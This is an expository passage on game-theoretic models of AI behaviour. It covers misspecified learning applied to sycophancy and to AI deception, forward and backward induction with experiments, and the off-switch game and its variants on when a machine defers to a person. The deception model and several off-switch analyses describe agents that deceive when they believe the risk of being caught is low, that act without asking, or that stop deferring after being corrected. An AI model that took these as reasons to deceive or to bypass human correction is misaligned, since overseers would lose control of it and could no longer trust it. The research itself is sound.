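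A different problem arises when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Evidence then leads it to the hypothesis that fits best, which may depend on the agent's own behaviour. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed Berk-Nash rationalizability to find the behaviour that can persist in such cases. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems.

Let Q(· | a) be the true probabilities of the consequences of action a, and let Q_θ(· | a) be the probabilities under the agent's model θ. If the agent takes its actions in proportions π, the models that fit its data best are those that minimize

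Σ π(a) × D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the true probabilities would. The agent's set of models is misspecified if, for some action, even the best model in the set has a positive divergence.

Suppose an agent mixes over the actions in a set and then believes only in the models that best fit the resulting data. The set is self-justifying if each action in it is a best reply to some belief that can be formed this way. An action is Berk-Nash rationalizable if it belongs to a self-justifying set, and it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it forms such a set by itself. An analyst can find the rationalizable actions by repeatedly removing every action that is not a best reply to any belief the remaining actions could produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Bayesian learner whose beliefs settle on the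 best-fitting models will take only rationalizable actions in the long run.

Xu and colleagues use this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users who are wrong. People approve of a sycophantic answer with probability s and an honest one with probability h. The assistant, however, can represent only models in which the two probabilities add up to 1: θ for agreement and 1 − θ for honesty. If it is sycophantic a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting model has

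θ = πs + (1 − π)(1 − h).

The assistant prefers sycophancy when θ is above 0.5. Suppose s is 0.6 and h is 0.8, so honesty is the better policy. An assistant that always agrees learns θ = 0.6 and concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it goes on agreeing. One that is always honest learns θ = 0.2 and stays honest. Both policies are stable, so the assistant's early behaviour can determine which one it ends up with. If s and h are both below 0.5, its current policy always looks worse than the alternative, and it may keep switching.

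The theorem for this model is that honesty is the only rationalizable policy exactly when h is above 0.5 and s is below 0.5. This result depends on the assumption that approval of honesty and approval of agreement are mirror images, which Xu and colleagues chose as a simple illustration. An assistant that could represent the two probabilities separately would only need h to exceed s.

The experiment tested the predictions on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model chose repeatedly between an honest and a sycophantic answer and saw the results of its last ten choices. The models settled on honesty where the theory predicted they would, varied widely between runs when both answers had high approval rates, and switched most often when both had low rates. This fits the theory, but an agent that only repeated approved choices and switched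 after failures would also switch most when both rates were low. The experiment therefore does not establish that the models confuse honesty with agreement.

The second model concerns deception. An agent can be honest and get 10, or deceive and get 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deception pays only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The true chance is higher, but the agent can believe only values within a certain range. Xu and colleagues prove that the position of this range determines what can persist:

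- If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent always deceives, however often it is caught.
- If the whole range lies above 0.45, it is always honest.
- If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is stable, but deception remains rationalizable. An honest agent never learns the true risk, so an optimistic belief can survive untested.

In the experiments, system prompts set these ranges. Models told the risk was at most 10 per cent deceived nearly all the time, even as the true risk approached certainty. Models told it was at least 90 per cent almost never deceived, even when the true risk was zero. Those given a range of 10 to 60 per cent fell in between. Since the prompts supplied the beliefs, the models may have just been following instructions, so the results don't show that training produces beliefs this resistant to evidence.

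Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an AI system can believe, as well as what it is rewarded for. One weakness of this approach is that, when the true risk is low, their pessimistic agent is honest only because it cannot represent the risk as low. It might stop being honest if its model of the world improved.

### Agents that model each other

A richer model of the other agent can supply a missing hypothesis, but two agents cannot always both have a complete and correct model of each other. A complete model of agent B includes B's model of agent A. If that model is also complete, it includes A's model of B, and so on without end. If each agent tried to predict the other by simulating it in full, neither simulation would finish. Even with unlimited computing power, Holmes and Moriarty could not both correctly predict the other's definite choice and choose the best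 reply to it, because one of them would always want to change his mind.

Level-k models stop the regress of beliefs about beliefs by having each agent assume that the other reasons less deeply. At most one agent in a pair can be right about this. Type spaces instead avoid the regress by deriving every level of belief from a shared list of types, but the agents or their designers must still agree on the list. Software that represents nested beliefs usually has to cut them off at some depth.

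The problem arises in practice when different developers deploy learning agents that will interact. Each developer's choice of agent is then a move in a game between the developers. Suppose two companies' agents repeatedly play the format game, and both companies want a fair result. Each company trains its agent with copies of itself until the copies alternate between tables and prose, which gives each side an average of 2. If one company's agent starts with a table and the other's with prose, and neither can adapt, they will mismatch in every round and each get 0. Both agents follow fair equilibrium strategies, but the strategies belong to different equilibria. Testing each agent with copies of itself would not reveal the problem.

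Agents can also fail because they start with different probabilities, or priors, about facts they cannot observe. Suppose one agent threatens another with serious damage unless it receives a payment. The target loses 4 if it pays and 10 if the threat is carried out. It doesn't know whether the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat, so it should pay only if it thinks the probability that the threatener can is above 0.4. A threatener that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the target to pay.

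If the threatener assumes that this probability is 0.5 for both of them, it expects payment and commits to the threat. If the target's prior is actually 0.3, the target refuses and the threat is carried out, which is bad for both. The target would have paid if they had shared a prior of 0.5, and the threatener would not have committed to the threat if they had shared a prior of 0.3. This can happen even if neither agent reasons badly, and in a one-off encounter they can't learn from the result.

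Developers could prevent such failures by agreeing in advance on how their agents will form these probabilities, at least for high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work well, because a target gains by understating how seriously it takes threats. A better rule might have both agents use whichever probability best fits the data they have both seen. The developers would still have to agree beforehand on how to measure fit and on which encounters are serious enough for the rule to apply.

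## Whether the positions lead to different actions

Agents can revise their beliefs in different ways and still make the same moves. In a large class of games, forward and backward induction predict the same course of play and differ only in their predictions of what an agent would do after an unexpected move.

### Reny's game solved both ways

In Reny's four-move game, the payoffs for stopping at moves 1 to 4 are (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), with Ann's payoff listed first. If nobody stops, the payoffs are (4, 0).

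By backward induction, Bob would stop at move 4 to get 3 instead of 0. Ann would therefore stop at move 3 to get 2 instead of 0. Bob would then stop at move 2 to get 2 instead of 1, so Ann stops at move 1 to get 3 instead of 1.

Under extensive-form rationalizability, Ann also stops at move 1, because two rounds of elimination remove her other plans. The first round removes her plan to continue and then stop at move 3, along with Bob's plan never to stop. The second removes her plan never to stop and Bob's plan to stop at move 2.

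The theories therefore differ only on what Bob would do if Ann continued anyway. If he reasoned backward, he would expect her to stop at move 3, so he would stop first. If he reasoned forward, he would infer that she was hoping for a payoff of 4, so he would continue. Let r be the probability he gives to Ann continuing at move 3. His expected payoff from continuing is 1 + 2r, which is more than the 2 he gets from stopping when r is above 1/2. If he guesses wrong in either direction, he gets 1 less than he could have.

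In the Centipede game, the two theories agree even about Bob's reply, because Ann passes up a payoff of only 1 and could still be aiming for the 3 she would get by stopping at move 3.

### Why the outcomes coincide

Battigalli proved in 1997 that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the backward-induction outcome in every finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties. A game has no relevant ties if, wherever a player moves, no two endings that are still possible give that player the same payoff. *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* (Heifetz and Perea, 2015) gives a direct proof. *The Logic of Backward Induction* (Arieli and Aumann, 2013) gives another that starts from a different rationality condition.

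The proof by Perea (2018), in *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome*, is easiest to follow in Reny's game. Suppose an analyst applies the forward-induction test but removes only one strategy at a time, starting from the end of the game:

1. Bob's plan never to stop goes.
2. Ann's plan never to stop goes, because Bob would stop at move 4.
3. Bob's plan to stop at move 4 goes, because Ann would now stop at move 3.
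4. Ann's plan to stop at move 3 goes, because Bob would now stop at move 2.

This leaves the backward-induction strategies, in which Bob stops at move 2. The usual procedure, which removes everything it can in each round, leaves Bob continuing at move 2. The order of removal changes what Bob would do at move 2, but play never gets there because Ann stops at move 1 in both cases.

Perea shows that this holds in general. He first describes extensive-form rationalizability as repeatedly applying one operation, which removes strategies that are not optimal under strong belief in the remaining ones. This operation is not monotonic, since starting from fewer strategies does not always leave fewer at the end, but a weaker form of monotonicity holds at the points that play can still reach. Every order of removal therefore gives the same outcomes, and backward induction is one such order.

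The theorem also applies when two agents use different theories. Every strategy that either theory allows follows the predicted path as long as the other agent does. So an agent that reasons forward and one that reasons backward will still reach the predicted outcome, provided neither makes a mistake.

The agents also don't need to know each other's attitudes to risk. In *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, Guarino (2023) studies games that specify only how each player ranks the outcomes, and finds that forward induction again selects the backward-induction outcome when information is perfect.

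Ties can make backward and forward reasoning lead to different outcomes. Suppose Bob gets 3 at the end of Reny's game whether or not he stops at move 4. The game then has the same structure as an example by Jing Chen and Silvio Micali. Ann may now hope for 4 without thinking Bob irrational. Under backward reasoning, Bob may still stop at move 2, because he may think Ann will stop at move 3, expecting him to stop at move 4. Under forward reasoning, he must continue, because only the hope of 4 explains why Ann gave up 3. The outcome (1, 2) is therefore possible under backward induction but not under forward induction.

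If each player moves only once, strong belief in rationality yields the whole backward-induction solution, including the choices at points that play doesn't reach. *King of the Hill* (2016) credits this result to Arieli and Aumann. In such games, Bob has no later move by Ann to reinterpret.

### What changes when agents move at the same time

With perfect information and no ties, working backward gives a single action at every decision point, so forward induction can't narrow the outcome further. In the outside-option game, backward reasoning leaves both formats open after In, and forward induction narrows the outcome to In-T and L. Backward reasoning also allows the user to work alone, or to choose In and find that the assistant has picked prose.

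Forward induction can narrow the set of possible outcomes but cannot add to it. Meier and Perea (2024) prove that every outcome it allows is also backwards rationalizable, confirming Perea's 2010 conjecture.

The strategies behind those outcomes can still be opposites. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* contains a game in which each theory selects a different reply. The payoffs below are invented to reproduce that game's structure. If the user works alone, the user gets 3 and the assistant gets 0. The assistant also has a third option, G, which is always its worst.

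| After In | Assistant picks L | Assistant picks R | Assistant picks G |
|---|---|---|---|
| User picks T | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| User picks B | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

An assistant that reasons backward assumes that the user does not expect G. T is then better for the user than B, so the assistant picks L. An assistant that reasons forward asks why the user would give up a payoff of 3. Only the payoff of 4 from B and G could explain it, so the assistant expects B and picks R. The user works alone under both theories, but an assistant that saw the user choose In would have to choose between the theories.

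This difference affects an assistant that joins a task partway through. If it doesn't know that the user could have worked alone, it picks L under either theory. When it finds out, an assistant that reasons forward switches to R. Meier and Perea define a principle that rules out such reversals, under which learning about earlier moves may refine a player's reasoning but never overturn it. Extensive-form rationalizability violates this principle. Meier and Perea propose a combination of forward and backward reasoning that satisfies it, and an assistant that uses this combination still picks L in this game.

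Common initial belief in rationality allows the most, as the table shows.

| Game | Extensive-form rationalizability | Common belief in future rationality | Common initial belief in rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reny's game | Ann stops at move 1; Bob would continue | Ann stops at move 1; Bob would stop | Ann stops at move 1; Bob might do either |
| Centipede game | Ann stops at move 1; Bob would stop | Ann stops at move 1; Bob would stop | Play may end at move 1, 2 or 3 |
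| Outside-option game | In-T and L | Out or In-T; L or R | Out or In-T; L or R |
| Game with option G | Out; the assistant would pick R | Out; the assistant would pick L | Out; the assistant might pick L or R |

In Reny's game, even the weakest position implies that Ann will stop immediately, because continuing gives her at most 2 against a rational Bob, however he interprets her first move. In the Centipede game, her best move does depend on his interpretation.

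### Outside options in the laboratory

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one of two players choose between a fixed payoff and a Battle of the Sexes. The option changed how people played, but the experimenters found only limited support for forward induction. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, point out that the option affected play in the same way in two different treatments. In one, the fixed payoff was high enough to rule out one of the player's later choices, as working alone does when it is worth 2 to the user. In the other, it was too low to rule out any, as when working alone is worth only 0.5, so forward induction gave no reason for play to change.

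Cooper and colleagues suggest that offering an option to only one player makes that player stand out, which helps both players settle on the same match. A match on that player's favourite is therefore weak evidence that anybody drew an inference from the forgone payoff. But some people do draw this inference. In *Forward induction*, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) collected detailed written reports from people playing a similar game. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and the people who wrote them tended to act on it.

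Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, tested forward induction against an obvious fair outcome. Their 154 students played in 13 sessions, mostly of 12 people, for 50 rounds with changing partners. Two players simultaneously chose between a 9–3 split in favour of player 1 and a 6–6 split, and both got nothing if their choices differed. In about half the plays, player 1 could first take an outside option worth 7 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. Forward induction implies that a player 1 who turns down 7 must be aiming for 9, so player 2 should accept 3.

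Player 1 took the option 88 per cent of the time, and fewer than 2 per cent of plays with the option ended in the 9–3 split. The table shows the outcomes when the players did bargain.

| | No outside option | After player 1 turned the option down |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose 9–3 | 11% | 57% |
| Player 2 chose 9–3 | 4% | 18% |
| Both chose 6–6 | 86% | 38% |
| Choices differed | 14% | 49% |

Player 2 accepted the unequal split more often after seeing player 1 give up 7. But aiming for 9 would have beaten the outside option only if player 2 accepted at least 78 per cent of the time, and the actual rate was 18 per cent. Player 2 was also right, on average, not to trust the inference that player 1 was aiming for 9. Since 57 per cent of entrants chose 9–3, accepting it was worth 1.7 to player 2, while insisting on 6–6 was worth 2.6. These averages come from only about 225 plays, and behaviour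 varied between sessions.

Fairness complicates the result, because some people would rather get nothing than accept 3 while somebody else gets 9. Balkenborg and Nagel calculate that if more than two-ninths of those in player 2's position feel this way, player 1 cannot gain by trying for 9. Estimates of this share from other bargaining experiments range from 40 to 70 per cent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against forward induction applied to the money payoffs, but weaker evidence against it when applied to the players' own preferences.

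Balkenborg and Nagel's fairness model also predicts that a fair-minded player 1 will give up the option in order to reach the 6–6 split, but few did. They suggest that the four-step argument for doing so was too long for most participants.

Brandts and colleagues tested forward induction in a market with room for one firm. The incumbent, and then a potential entrant, could pay half the cost of production in advance. Both then decided at the same time whether to pay the rest and compete. Paying in advance and then staying out makes no sense, so an advance payment signals an intention to compete. Forward induction favours the entrant, who can send this signal last. But in 25 rounds with 72 participants, the incumbent became the monopolist three times as often as the entrant. Advance payments influenced later choices, but many participants seem to have believed that whoever moves first has the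 advantage.

### Centipede games

In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), the first player stopped immediately in only 37 of 662 games. Forward and backward induction both predict an immediate stop, so the result doesn't help choose between them. It is evidence against their shared assumption that players are rational, care only about their own payments, and believe the same of each other.

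*Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016) reports two common explanations for why players continue. A player may think that the opponent could be an altruist who usually continues, or that the opponent's real payoffs differ from those the experimenter intended. In either case, even a selfish and perfectly rational player may have good reason to continue.

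Experiments with expert chess players in the Centipede game have given conflicting results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that the players often stopped at the first move. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found that the players almost never did, although many of them solved a different game correctly by backward induction. A player who continues may therefore still be able to reason backward.

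### Experiments that separate forward from backward reasoning

Reny's game is a better test, because the two theories disagree about Bob's reply. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge put 50 students with little or no knowledge of game theory in Bob's position, against a computer that often continued at move 1. Each student played 48 games, in which the two sides took turns opening trapdoors under a falling marble. The students knew that the program always played a best reply to some plan they might have and that it did not learn from earlier games, so they had no reason to treat its first move as a slip.

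Swapping the computer's payoffs for stopping at moves 1 and 3 turns Reny's game into a Centipede game. A player who uses backward induction should stop in both games, while one who uses forward induction should continue in Reny's game and stop in the Centipede game. Of the 50 students, 42 continued at least as often in Reny's game as in the Centipede game, which seems to favour forward induction.

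The results of a third game undermine that reading. It began at move 2, so the computer had given nothing up, and both theories recommend stopping. If students continued in Reny's game because of the payoff the computer had forgone, they should have continued less often here. Only 6 did, while 24 continued more often. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that many students looked only at the computer's next choice. In Reny's game it could take a safe 2 or gamble on 4. In the Centipede game the safe payoff was 3, so a gamble seemed less likely.

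Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, ran a new version of the experiment with 50 students. They changed the payoffs so that the two games differed only in what the computer gave up at move 1. Students again stopped more often in the Centipede game, and the difference was statistically significant. But only 14 students clearly showed this pattern, while 5 showed the reverse and 31 showed little difference. In the shortened game, where both theories recommend stopping, only 13 stopped in more than half of the rounds.

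In their written answers, 40 students described taking risks themselves, and 39 expected the computer to take risks. Many thought its first move was an ordinary attempt to win more and needed no explanation. Kindness also influenced some choices. In some games the student's last choice affected only the computer's payoff, and students who reached that choice gave it the larger amount 40 per cent of the time. One wrote that "even against the computer it felt wrong" to do otherwise.

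The second experiment is fairly good evidence that a forgone payoff influences some people. It also shows that neither theory describes how most of these students chose. Because the students were playing against a program, the experiment doesn't show how they would have interpreted the same move by a person.

### When the choice of policy matters

An agent can check whether its policy for revising beliefs affects a particular choice:

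1. Find the belief at which its best action changes. In the outside-option game, the assistant should switch from R to L when the probability of a table passes 3/4. In Reny's game, Bob should continue when the probability that Ann will continue at move 3 passes 1/2.
2. Work out which beliefs each policy allows at that point.
3. If all of them fall on the same side of the threshold, the policy makes no difference to this choice. If they fall on both sides, it does.
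4. Do the same for any earlier choice by another agent that depends on how this agent would respond.

Forward and backward induction lead to the same outcome in a game with perfect information, known payoffs and no relevant ties, as long as nobody departs from the predicted path. The choice between them can matter once somebody does, or from the start if agents move simultaneously. A system that will encounter mistakes, hidden choices or users with unfamiliar goals should therefore not rely on the equivalence theorem.

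When the policies lead to different actions and the other agent is a person, data on what people do in that situation should carry more weight than either theory. In Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment, player 2 should accept the 9–3 split only if at least two-thirds of those who turn down the option are aiming for it. The observed share was 57 per cent, so an assistant playing as player 2 should have insisted on 6–6, although forward induction leads to accepting 9–3.

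## When a machine should let a person decide

In the games so far, each agent makes its own choice. An AI system can often propose a plan instead and let a person approve or stop it. Asking protects against the system's own mistakes if it expects the person to judge the plan well, but may replace a good decision with a bad one if it expects the person to judge badly.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced the standard model of this choice. A machine has a plan whose value to a person is U. The machine moves first and has three options:

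- Act: carry out the plan without asking, which is worth U.
- Defer: propose the plan and wait. The result is worth U if the person lets the plan go ahead and 0 if the person switches the machine off.
- Shut down: switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The assistant in the outside-option game preferred prose regardless of what the user wanted, but the machine here aims only for what is best for the person. Only the person knows U, and they can't fully explain it, so the machine has only a probability distribution over U's possible values.

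Suppose the person is rational, which here means that they stop the plan exactly when U is negative. Acting is then worth the average of U, written E[U]. Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person keeps every good plan and turns every bad one into 0. Deferring is at least as good as both other options because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the machine believes about U. Deferring is strictly better than the alternatives if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the person's decision is free information about whether U is positive or negative.

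The result also requires the machine to believe that the person's decision depends on U. If the person let the plan go ahead with probability p whatever its value, deferring would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and shutting down.

If the machine is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the person. Deferring to a rational person is then only as good as the machine's best alternative, and any chance that the person will decide wrongly makes deferring worse.

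### How much error is too much

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision.

| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 |
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e |

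Deferring beats acting only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the plan is bad. The two numbers match whenever the possible gain and loss are equal. If the plan is good with probability g, and g is above one-half, acting is worth 20g − 10 and deferring is worth 10(g − e), so deferring is better when e is below 1 − g. The machine should therefore defer if the probability that the person misjudges the plan is lower than the probability that the plan is bad. A machine that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good should defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

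The type of error the person makes also matters. Let a be the probability that the person stops a good plan, and b the probability that they approve a bad one. In the example, deferring is better than acting by 4(1 − b) − 6a. If the person approves everything, the two options are equal, so careless approval alone never gives the machine a reason not to ask, as long as asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff. But deferring is worse than acting if the person stops more than two-thirds of the good plans, even if they catch every bad one.

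Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the general formula behind these calculations. They objected that the original paper was not fully game-theoretic, because it treated the person as an irrational player. It also assumed a normal distribution for U and one particular pattern of error. Wängberg and colleagues instead model the person as a rational player with random goals, who maximizes U with some probability and otherwise minimizes it. Since the person has only two options, minimizing U simply means choosing the wrong one, so the model covers any pattern of error. Deferring is worth

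P(good) × P(approve | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(approve | bad) × average loss.

Whether a person's error is a one-off slip or a sign of lasting bad judgement matters only if the machine will deal with that person again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model errors with the logit rule described earlier, under which people err less when more is at stake. A person who is wrong 40 per cent of the time about a plan worth 10 or −10 would be wrong 49 per cent of the time about one worth 1 or −1. The rule may underestimate errors in important decisions, since the plans with the most at stake may also be the hardest to understand. The paper describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is not a reliable judge, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

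If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

σ² × R − |μ| × C.

R is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to approve as U rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Suppose μ is 2, and the person perceives the plan's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. If the standard deviation of the machine's belief about that value is also 10, deferring gains about 1.9. If it is 1, deferring loses about 0.8, even though the person's error has the same standard deviation in both cases.

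Developers can't get useful deference just by making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a machine for customers with unknown preferences. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but also made it less useful, especially when it had many plans to choose from. The model assumes the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Other sources of information could weaken its reason to ask.

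### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. It keeps the other assumptions that favour deferring: the two share a goal, the person is rational, asking carries no penalty, and both know the rules of the game. Even so, the machine should sometimes act without asking.

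In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely, and stopping the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
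| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects an average value of −1 and stops the code, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and approves it. The average value is 1. Both decisions are wrong for legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

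Under this policy, the person can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. The person can read the request as purposeful, much as the assistant in the outside-option game can read the move In. If the assistant could report the type of code, the person would make the right decision in all four cases, and asking every time would be worth 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when one side can tell the other everything it has seen. Some best policy has the machine always defer if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows.

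Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the system defer to them less. In a variant of the example, the code is type A or B and the system has three versions.

| Value of running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The person then approves only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If the person sees the whole version number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The person then stops code B on version 1.0 and approves it otherwise, which avoids only the combination worth −5 and raises the average to 1.33. The extra information allows this higher average only if the assistant asks less often, because a person on version 1.0 who didn't know the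 type of code would stop code A as well.

The machine may also defer less if it has less information, or if it can send a few more messages but still cannot report everything. Garber and colleagues explain that any change in what the machine and the person know changes which combinations of cases they can approve together, and the best available combination may require more asking or less. Most of these effects remain even if the person ignores what the machine's request reveals. Giving such a person more information can lower the average payoff, which never happens with a person who reasons fully. Developers therefore can't rely on giving people more information to make a machine defer more.

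### Learning what the person wants

The off-switch game takes the machine's belief about U as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon add an earlier stage in which the person tells the machine which options they prefer. In their example, a person chooses between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine uses these choices to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe compared with their usual one. It then makes the new recipe, does nothing, or defers to the person.

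They find Wängberg and colleagues' model of a person who sometimes minimizes their own utility counterintuitive. They instead model a boundedly rational person who sees the value of each option with some random error. Their main results match those of the original game.

| | Machine certain of the person's values | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
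| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

If asking carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of the person's values never defers, even to a person who never errs. Without a penalty, deferring is only as good as the machine's best alternative, so even a small penalty makes deferring worse. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the ability to switch a machine off should not attach a penalty to communicating with it.

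Sometimes a person can't rank two options. The options may be too similar to tell apart, or the person may have several conflicting goals, such as taste and cost. With several goals, one option is clearly better only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational and the machine is uncertain, no alternative is clearly better than deferring. But deferring may not be clearly better than the alternatives either, in which case the theory doesn't determine whether the machine should defer. They expect machines to defer more often when people have several goals, because several goals are harder to estimate, but they don't prove this.

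Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A method that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes did, and their decisions were fairly similar. The simulation mainly illustrates the theorem, since a machine with a single estimate acts as if it were certain. But it also shows that an ordinary engineering decision about how to represent preferences can remove a machine's reason to defer. The theory also assumes that the person and the machine start from the same known probabilities, which Benavoli and colleagues think is unlikely in real applications.

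### More than one machine

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines that can each choose between two actions or ask a person to choose for them. The machines are unsure which of two games they are playing. The person follows a fixed rule and picks the better action with a known probability. Dable-Heath and colleagues assume this because a real person is unlikely to understand the machines well enough to reason strategically about them.

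If each machine's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the machines ask the person more often when the person is more reliable. But if one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, where the best action always depends on the other player's, a machine with some beliefs can ask more often as the person becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by computing equilibria, and they call it counterintuitive. Each machine's choice affects what is best for the other, so the error threshold for a single machine no longer applies.

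Dable-Heath and colleagues also model a machine that defends a computer network against an adversary. Only the defender can ask a person for help, and the adversary doesn't know that the person exists. If the person is rational and wants what the defender wants, the defender should ask whenever it is unsure which reply is better. Asking a person who chooses at random is at best as good as acting alone, and the defender should never ask one who always picks the worse action. The person in this model sees the adversary's move before giving advice, an advantage that a real supervisor may lack. They expect defenders to ask less when there are more possible actions or more adversaries, because defenders then learn less from the person's answer.

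### After the person presses the switch

In all these models the machine decides before the person does, but a system that stays in use must also interpret the person's decision. Suppose the machine was certain that the plan was worth 10, that the person knew this, and that the person was rational. It proposed the plan anyway, because asking had no downside, and the person pressed the switch. The machine had given this event probability zero, so it must revise at least one of its beliefs. If it stops as instructed and has a different plan tomorrow, whether it should ask again depends partly on what it concludes today.

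The positions on surprises give different answers.

| Position | About the person | About the plan | Ask tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief in rationality | They chose rationally | It was bad, if the person knew its value | Yes |
| Belief in future rationality | They may have erred but will choose well tomorrow | It may have been good or bad | Yes |
| Initial belief in rationality only | They may be rational or not | It may have been good or bad | Either is allowed |
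| Estimates that allow for error | They may be more careless than expected | It is more likely to have been bad than the machine thought | Depends on the estimates |

When a person stops the machine's plan, strong belief requires the machine to keep treating the person as rational, because a rational person would stop a bad plan. The machine therefore concludes that it misjudged the plan. This conclusion depends on the person knowing the plan's value. A rational person who sees only part of the situation, as in the file-deletion example, may stop a good plan, so the machine can conclude only that the plan looked bad to the person.

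The plan could also have been good if the person who pressed the switch was irrational. A machine that strongly believed the plan was good would keep that belief and stop trusting the person. It can't strongly believe separately that the plan is good and that the person is rational, for the same reason that the assistant in the outside-option game could not. Developers therefore have to decide which belief takes priority, as in Catonini's example of the bribe. If they want the machine to learn from corrections, trust in the person's judgement must rank above confidence in the plan. The opposite order makes more sense in the case of the toddler in the car.

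A machine that expects a person to decide rationally in the future doesn't need to know why they pressed the switch. It may think the press was a mistake and the plan was good, but because it expects the person's next decision to be sound, deferring is still at least as good as acting. It would therefore keep deferring even to a toddler who had already pressed the switch ten times for no reason.

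If the machine believes the person is rational only at the start, one surprise can end its reason to defer. It may decide that the person is unreliable and that its own judgement was right.

A machine that allows for error from the start can use Bayes' rule, but its prior confidence affects what it learns. Suppose half of all supervisors are careful and err 1 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and err 40 per cent of the time, so the machine expects an average error rate of about 20 per cent. Tomorrow's plan has a 70 per cent chance of being good, with equal stakes, so the machine should defer to anyone who errs less than 30 per cent of the time. Today its developer requires it to ask, and the person stops today's plan.

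| Machine's confidence in today's plan | 99% | 60% |
|---|---|---|
| After the press, probability that the plan was bad | 4% | 72% |
| After the press, probability that the person is careless | 95% | 54% |
| Expected error rate tomorrow | 38% | 22% |
| Should it ask tomorrow? | No | Yes |

The confident machine treats the correction mostly as evidence that the person is unreliable, so it becomes less willing to defer to them on another plan, even one it is much less sure about. This reasoning is correct if its 99 per cent confidence was justified, but if it was overconfident, it has misjudged the person and become harder to correct.

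### What developers tell their models to presume

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should behave when a person's instructions are unclear or look odd. One can read this guidance as a theory of belief revision, though neither company presents it that way.

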